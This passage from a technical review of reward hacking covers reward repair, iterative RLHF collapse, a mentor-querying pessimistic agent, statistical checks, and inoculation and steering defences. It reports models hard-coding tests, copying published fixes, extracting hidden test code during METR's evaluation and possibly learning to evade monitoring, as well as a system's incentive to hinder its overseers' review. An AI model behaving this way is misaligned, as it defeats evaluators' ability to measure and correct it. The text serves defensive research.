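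Developers could also search for errors before a policy exploits them. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) do this for simulators that learn to predict an environment. They train an adversary to find behaviour for which the simulator is badly wrong, then collect real data on that behaviour. In control tasks, this cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for planning. They propose the same approach for reward hacking in RLHF.

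### Repairing a hand-written reward

Sometimes the designers have written a reward that is mostly right. In the traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible goal apart from a few situations, such as a car blocking the slip road. Learning a whole new reward from comparisons would discard what the designers already knew. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy and learn only a correction to it. Their method, *preference-based reward repair*, repeats these steps:

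1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the designers' proxy.
2. Generate complete runs from this policy and from a *reference policy* that the designers already have, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. Show people pairs made up of one run from each policy, and ask which is better.
4. Fit a correction $g$ to all the preferences collected so far, and add it to the original proxy.

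The pairing works for the same reason as in the deadline example. If the trained policy has found an exploit, almost every pair contrasts the exploit with ordinary behaviour.

A preference can show that the proxy ranked two runs wrongly, but not which score is wrong. Suppose the proxy gives 8 to a run in which a car blocks the slip road and 5 to ordinary driving, and people prefer the ordinary driving. A standard method might change both scores, raising ordinary driving to 6.6 and lowering the blocking run to 6.4. A better driving strategy with a score of 6 would then rank below both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead lower the score of the rejected run. The blocking run falls to just below 5, and the better strategy ranks first.

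They do this with two extra terms in the training loss:

$$\mathcal L(g)=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r+g)+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy was right}}{\text{average}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy was wrong}}{\text{average}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right].$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss on comparisons, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changes to runs that the proxy already ranked correctly. The $\lambda_2$ term discourages raising the score of a preferred run, so most of the correction falls on the rejected one. Both terms suit a proxy whose main error is giving scores that are too high. Their weights shrink over the rounds, so with enough preferences the method can also learn other kinds of correction.

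### What reward repair guarantees

If the process settles, so that the best policy for the repaired reward is the same in two consecutive rounds, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the true objective (Theorem 4.3). The repaired reward then no longer leads to reward hacking (Corollary 4.5), as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define it. Their definition is adapted from Laidlaw and colleagues and uses the reference policy as the standard of comparison.

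The proof uses the *regret* of a run, which measures how much worse its actions were than the best available ones, so luck doesn't affect it. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs have no regret under that reward, and no reference run can rank above them. The policy hasn't changed since the last round, so people have already compared its runs with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward is consistent with all their answers. People therefore never preferred a reference run, and the policy must be at least as good as the reference policy on average.

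This argument needs strong assumptions:

- People make no mistakes, and they judge runs by regret instead of by how well things turned out.
- They compare every possible run of the trained policy with every possible run of the reference policy.
- The correction fits all their answers, and training finds the best policy for the repaired reward.
- The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero.

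The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, or bound how many comparisons this would take. A more elaborate version of the method sometimes compares two other policies, chosen because the data leave the difference between them most uncertain. Under different assumptions, including that a run's total reward is a weighted sum of known features, this version's average regret per round is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test it, because finding the two policies is intractable in complicated environments.

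They tested the simpler version in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments described earlier. Most of the reference policies imitated a few demonstrations or real-world decisions, and the tomato one watered only some of the plants. After two corrections, reward repair achieved a clearly higher true reward than every alternative in three environments. In traffic, it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. The final policies beat the reference policy in every environment. They also beat policies trained on the original proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' divergence penalties, which fits the earlier finding that such penalties work poorly when the reference policy is far from good behaviour.

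The new preference loss and the way the method chooses comparisons both contributed. With the ordinary preference loss, training became less stable, and the repaired reward overrated the reference policy's mediocre actions. Methods that used the new loss but chose their comparisons differently were less efficient than the full method, except in traffic. Reward repair still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised, and when the proxy underrated some good behaviour.

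All the labels came from simulated people who compared total rewards and made random errors, so the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. Each result averages only three training runs. Real people might also struggle to compare runs, since a single one in the glucose simulator lasts 5,760 steps. When the researchers trained a policy on the final glucose reward for longer than they had during the repair, the policy's true reward eventually fell, so a developer who extends training should also collect more comparisons.

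### When the policy shapes its own reward model

Once the policy's answers become the reward model's training data, the policy affects how it will be scored later. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate this effect. They treat retraining as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then fits the answers it receives. If the policy took the retraining into account, it would maximise

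$$\tilde r(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)+\langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\rangle.$$

The vector $I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if answer $y$ appeared slightly more often in its training data, and $\bar g$ describes which shifts would raise the policy's average score. Their product is the effect of $y$ on the policy's future score. Ordinary training omits this term and maximises only the current score.

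Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission can lead to *alignment collapse*. The policy concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates, and the reward model then trains mostly on those answers. If the reward model is too simple to represent the true objective, fitting those answers may make it less accurate on others, which creates new errors to exploit. In a small simulation, ordinary training first approached the best action and then drifted away from it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model had too little capacity, and using a larger one helped substantially, so that seems the natural first remedy.

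Their own remedy puts an approximation of the missing term back. In its simplest form, which assumes that the reward model learns from numerical ratings, the correction to an answer's score is proportional to

$$-(\hat r-r^*)\,\|\nabla\hat r\|^2,$$

where $\nabla\hat r$ measures how strongly the answer's score responds to changes in the reward model. Overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain, as they would after retraining. Nobody knows the true reward $r^*$, so the practical version looks at how the score has just changed. If retraining lowered an answer's score from 2.5 to 1.5, the method subtracts a further amount in proportion to the fall, on the assumption that the score hasn't finished falling.

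The researchers tried both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with another copy of the model standing in for human judgement. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight answers and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. A separate model then judged the results on 817 questions that test truthfulness. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary training in 63% of comparisons, but a developer who had those preferences for every candidate answer could just pick the best one. The practical version had a small advantage, winning 55% of comparisons, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

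The theory assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit to its data, which isn't true of large neural networks. It also assumes that the labels are accurate. The far-sighted policy still maximises a score, the one it will get after retraining. If evaluators consistently overrate logs that hide errors, retraining will raise the scores of such logs, and the far-sighted policy will produce more of them.

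### An agent that asks a mentor

Retraining corrects mistakes only after the system has made them, so where a single mistake would be a catastrophe, the system needs to ask for help before acting. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. The agent considers a large set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches $\beta$, then looks for the policy whose worst result across these models is best.

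The agent also has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It asks the mentor to act when this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or when the worst-case value is zero. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. If the mentor's estimated value is 0.7 and the agent's worst case is 0.3, the agent has a 20% chance of asking. Once its worst case has risen to 0.65, the chance is 2.5%.

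The main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event $E$, and imagine a world that is identical to the real one until $E$ occurs, after which the reward is zero forever. No observation can rule this world out while $E$ hasn't happened. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep it under consideration, any plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose something else or ask the mentor. Let $w_E$ be the probability that the agent initially gave to this imagined world. Then the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, over its whole lifetime, with a probability of at least

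$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. This kind of untestable explanation makes the agent safer here, although it weakened the KL limit in the later work by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 99.999999%. The theorem also assumes that the agent's set of models includes the real world, that real rewards are always positive, and that a program could detect $E$ without too much computing. It doesn't cover harms that have already happened, such as an invented deadline, or that the mentor causes. The pessimism also discourages unprecedented good events as much as bad ones.

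Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and it can do better. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions and one earns twice the reward, the agent learns to take that one more than half the time. But performance here means the reward the agent receives. If that reward is an incomplete proxy, the agent may match the mentor on the proxy and do worse on the true objective, provided it causes nothing unprecedented in doing so.

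The probability of asking the mentor falls to zero, but the theorem gives no rate. If the agent asks with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it asks about 14 times in a million steps. If the probability is $1/\sqrt t$, it asks about 2,000 times. Both rates are consistent with the theorem, so a developer can't use the theorem to estimate how much of the mentor's time the agent will need.

The agent requires too much computation to be used in practice. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about $10^{414}$ such sequences, and the algorithm must evaluate each one under every world model that the agent still considers. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent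 as tractable only when the set of models is very simple, and hope that approximations will keep some of its caution.

### Keeping the ability to intervene

All these methods fail if people can no longer change the system. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the off-switch always works and each new proxy takes effect at once, and they stress that the system must not hinder people from adjusting it. An incomplete proxy can give the system an incentive to hinder them. Even when the recommendation service reaches its best state, its proxy score can still rise. A service that planned ahead to maximise that score would therefore score higher by delaying the designers' next review, for instance by making the effects on diversity harder to see.

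Cohen and Hutter offer a partial answer. They show in a corollary that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent has nothing to gain by causing an unprecedented event, and disabling an off-switch is such an event if neither the agent nor the mentor has done it before. Neither reward repair nor ordinary retraining has a comparable guarantee, so developers who use either method have to protect the off-switch, the labels and the saved copies of earlier policies by other means, such as denying the system access to them.

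## Testing whether the assumptions hold

The guarantees in the earlier sections rest on assumptions about the proxy, the base policy and the human judges. A developer can check some of these assumptions with a *trusted evaluation*, a slow and costly judgement that the developer treats as close to the true objective and doesn't use in training. Each check covers only the behaviour the developer samples and depends on the trusted evaluation being right.

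### How closely the proxy follows the true reward

The penalty on unfamiliar behaviour depends on $r$, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. To estimate it for a chatbot, the developer draws answers at random from the base policy and gives each a proxy score and a trusted score. For an agent, the developer should sample one step from each run, choosing step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ so that the sample follows the occupancy measure. Using hundreds of steps from a few runs would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

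The usual interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation,

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ samples. With 400 samples and an estimate of 0.6, $z$ is 0.69 with a margin of 0.10 either way, and converting back gives a 95% interval for $r$ of 0.53 to 0.66. The penalty factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ then lies between about 0.85 and 0.75. The developer should use the lower correlation, and so the factor of 0.85, because too weak a penalty loses the guarantee while too strong a penalty only gives up some improvement.

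| Samples | 95% interval for $r$ | Penalty factor at the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.53 to 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 1,600 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.82 |

If the two scores are jointly normal, as the interval assumes, a few hundred labels are probably enough, because more labels hardly change the penalty here. Rare large errors break that assumption. In the earlier deadline example, where the reward model overrates an invented deadline that appears in one answer in 10,000, the correlation is 0.995. A sample of 400 answers has a 96% chance of containing no invented deadline, in which case the two scores agree perfectly and the estimated correlation is 1. The penalty factor would then be 0 instead of 0.10, and Theorem 5.1 would guarantee a gain of seven standard deviations for a policy that always invents deadlines. With the correct factor, the theorem gives no guarantee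 for that policy.

Mistakes in the trusted evaluation also affect the estimate. Random mistakes lower the measured correlation, which makes the developer more cautious than necessary. The correlation rises when the trusted evaluation and the proxy share mistakes, as may happen when the experts read the same incomplete logs as the ordinary evaluators and miss the same hidden failures.

A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the base policy's behaviour also may not last once the proxy is optimised. In all five environments Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the two rewards were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down after optimisation. A drop in correlation on the trained policy's behaviour can therefore serve as a warning, although the bounds use only the correlation under the base policy.

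### How common a rare harm could be

If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to 0.16%.

If training is capped so that no answer can become more than 16 times likelier, a test of the base policy also limits how often any policy trained under that cap can give harmful answers. A base rate of up to 0.1% allows a rate of up to 1.6% after training. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the developer would need about 48,000 trials of the base policy with no harmful answers. Testing the trained policy directly would take only 3,000 such trials, but the result would apply to that policy alone, and the developer would have to repeat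 the test after any further training.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the questions the system will face and that the evaluator recognises every failure. If the evaluator recognises only half of them, the limit is 0.2%, or 3.2% under the cap. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so asking 300 questions ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 trials.

### Extreme errors and shared errors

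A KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so the developer should look at how the largest scores are distributed. Kwa and colleagues used three methods. They plotted the sorted scores against what a normal distribution would produce, did the same for an exponential distribution, and calculated the *Hill estimator*. If $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the sorted scores, all positive, the Hill estimator is

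$$\hat\xi_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{s_{(i)}}{s_{(k+1)}}.$$

When the probability of exceeding $t$ falls like $t^{-\alpha}$, the estimate settles near $1/\alpha$ over a range of $k$. For the chat model's answers, it never settled, which suggested a light tail, as did the exponential plot. For random strings, the estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, which would correspond to a probability falling like $t^{-5}$. However, it fluctuated elsewhere, and one plot had an outlier. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the chat model's answers because random strings are an unrealistic base policy.

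No finite sample can rule out a heavy tail, because the definition depends on values beyond the largest one observed. If only one answer in a million has an extreme error, a sample of 16,000 has a 1.6% chance of including one, though training may later make such answers common. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a limited text length has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, the developer wants to know whether the policy can produce answers with very large errors, and deliberately searching for high-scoring nonsense tests this better than random sampling.

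Errors that several reward models share need a different check, because they don't show up as disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose each of five reward models has an error variance of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average of the five then has an error variance of 0.84. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would estimate each model's error variance from the spread between the models, which gives only about 0.2. They would then divide by five and put the variance of the average at 0.04, about a twentieth of the correct value.

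With trusted scores for the same answers, the developer can calculate each reward model's errors and measure how strongly those errors are correlated across models. This finds shared errors only on the kinds of answer in the sample, and only where the trusted evaluator doesn't make the same mistake. If the developer already suspects a particular error, planting cases that would trigger it is more efficient. For instance, the developer could hide installation failures in some runs and see whether every reward model gives the clean-looking logs a high score.

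### Deciding when to stop training

During training, the developer scores saved versions of the policy with the trusted evaluation and stops when the score falls. But a score can also fall by chance. Suppose the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 and the developer evaluates 400 new answers from each version. Each version's average score then has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.07. If the developer compares 20 versions with the base policy and stops as soon as one looks worse at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 64%. Testing each version at the 0.25% level keeps that chance below 5%, but training then stops only if a version scores at least 0.20 below the base policy. At any one check, this rule would miss a real loss of that size about half the time.

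Before training starts, the developer should write down how often to evaluate, how many answers to use, how large a fall in the evaluation score ends the run, and which version to keep. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss a bad result as noise while the proxy score is still rising.

The final check needs questions that weren't used to choose the version. If all 20 versions are equally good, the highest average score will overstate that version's quality by 0.09 on average, purely by chance. Fresh questions remove that bias but not errors in the trusted evaluation itself, and choosing the best of 20 versions mildly optimises for the score on that evaluation.

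Average scores can also miss an exploit that someone reading the runs would notice. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a model trained partly on software repairs, describes agents that found the published fix for a bug and copied it. Their repairs passed the tests, so the reward went up. The developers audited runs throughout training and searched the training environments for loopholes. They found many that they hadn't observed during training and that their existing clean-up procedures didn't cover.

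### When the trusted evaluation is wrong

The trusted evaluation is also a proxy, and optimisation can exploit it too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack the reward model that stood in for human judgement in their RLHF experiments, so they didn't train a policy on it.

A capable model can also exploit an evaluation during the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half of the time. The result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

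| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In one case, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but even that figure may be too high if some cheating went undetected, or too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Long tasks were also scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and discarding the cheating attempts left several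 informative long tasks without data.

METR adds that a later model with fewer detected incidents could be more worrying, because it might have learned during training to evade the monitoring. A developer who trains a model until it passes a check can no longer treat a pass as independent evidence.

Evaluations can also be wrong when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that expert engineers had already screened for quality. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. One test, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used another name failed. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the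 full set, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

The same benchmark could also give scores that were too high. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the problem for some tasks, which means it had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Its automated pipeline flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and its human reviewers flagged 249.

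The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The pipeline considered only 531 tasks sound, so at least 56 of those passes must have been on tasks it considered broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that cover too little and so accept incomplete work. Copying may explain other passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' edit histories.

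A developer should have people recheck a sample of the trusted evaluation's verdicts, including the passes. OpenAI's first audit looked only at tasks a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but reward hacking is more likely to show up among the passes.

### What to do after a failed check

If trusted scores fall during training, the developer should stop and return to the last version that scored well. Training for longer won't help, because the proxy will keep rewarding whatever caused the fall. If the correlation is too low, the developer should relabel the data, preferably with evaluators who can see what the first ones couldn't. Xiaomi turned examples of reward hacking from early experiments into training data and reports that this improved its model's behaviour, though it also used audits and explicit instructions.

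If rare harms are the problem, the developer can tighten the limit on optimisation. For example, if the test results are consistent with a base rate of 0.1% and the developer will accept 0.5%, the cap must be 5 instead of 16. If very large scores appear, Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe, so clipping the reward is a simple remedy where extreme rewards are never real. If the trusted evaluation is wrong, the developer has to repair it first, since every other check relies on it. Each remedy needs a new test on fresh data.

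### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

No theorem supports two recent methods for reducing reward hacking, so the only evidence for them comes from tests like these. The first is *inoculation prompting*, which leaves a flawed training signal unchanged and changes the instructions to match it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on programming answers that hard-coded the expected test result instead of solving the problem. During training, they added an instruction asking for code that would work only on the given test, and they removed it afterwards. The aim is for the model to learn to hard-code only when asked.

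The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way hacked less and gave more correct solutions than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training, although every training example was a hack. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt. In three other settings, the method also made models less likely to agree with users' wrong answers, write abusive replies, or rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

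Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction that strongly produces the bad behaviour before training. Across four tests, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the instruction worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. The developer also has to know the bad behaviour in advance, and early results suggest that longer training may weaken the protection.

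Another drawback is that a user can ask for the behaviour again. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested a version that adds clean examples to the training data, and a new version that replaces the English instruction with an invented token. They remove the token before release, so users can't type it. The table gives the rate of hard-coding on new programming problems for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Before this training, the model hard-coded 31.5% of the time when the prompt contained the instruction.

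| Training | Without the instruction | When a user types the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| English instruction and clean examples | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Invented token and clean examples | 4.4% | 29.7% |

Both inoculated models still wrote correct code about 65% of the time. However, the invented token hides the behaviour without deleting it. An attacker with access to the weights recovered part of a different bad behaviour, reckless advice, in two of three models. The token also failed to prevent harassment and excessive agreement with users.

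These experiments trained models on example answers. The evidence is more mixed for reinforcement learning, where the policy finds its own exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two smaller Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly every time during training but hardly ever once the instruction was removed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that inoculated models scored about the same on tests for wider misbehaviour as models that never learned to hack. Training a model on documents to make it believe hacking is acceptable did not give the same protection, although the model expressed the belief. However, Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 study in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They also report that Anthropic has used the method when training some Claude models.

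### Steering internal representations

The second method changes the model's internal activity while it works. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, which no honest solution could pass. From labelled runs, they compared the model's internal activity when it was planning a hack with its activity when it was declining to. The difference gives a direction $v$. If $h$ is the activity at one layer, they cap how far it can go in that direction:

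$$h\leftarrow h-\max(0,\ v^\top h-\tau)\,v.$$

Activity below the threshold $\tau$ stays unchanged. The researchers also tried adding a fixed amount of a direction at every step, and finding directions by optimisation. Each setting had 60 runs, two on each of 30 tasks. They used the original tasks with correct tests to check that the model could still program.

| Method | Hacked the corrupted tests | Solved the original tasks |
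|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Best added direction | 0% | 82% |
| Written rules against hacking | 2% | 77% |

Fifteen of the 20 steering settings reduced hacking to between 0% and 3%. The written rules did as well as most of them and are far simpler. However, the rules lost most of their effect when the user's request included one extra sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests.

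Finding no hacks in 60 runs is consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%. Because each task was run twice, the 60 runs may be equivalent to only about 30 independent trials, which would be consistent with a rate of nearly 10%. The rise in solved tasks from 75% to 82% could be due to chance, and choosing the best of 20 settings on the same runs probably exaggerates it. On 309 questions outside programming, the strongest setting cut hacking from 42% to 6% but raised the share of incoherent or otherwise unusable answers from 4% to 11%.

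Steering a model at the time of use does not change the incentives in training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared suppressing a hacking direction while the model generates its training answers with using the same signal to reduce how much the model learns from hacks. The second method worked better. The paper's explanation is that a model under suppression alone can still learn to get around the blocked direction.
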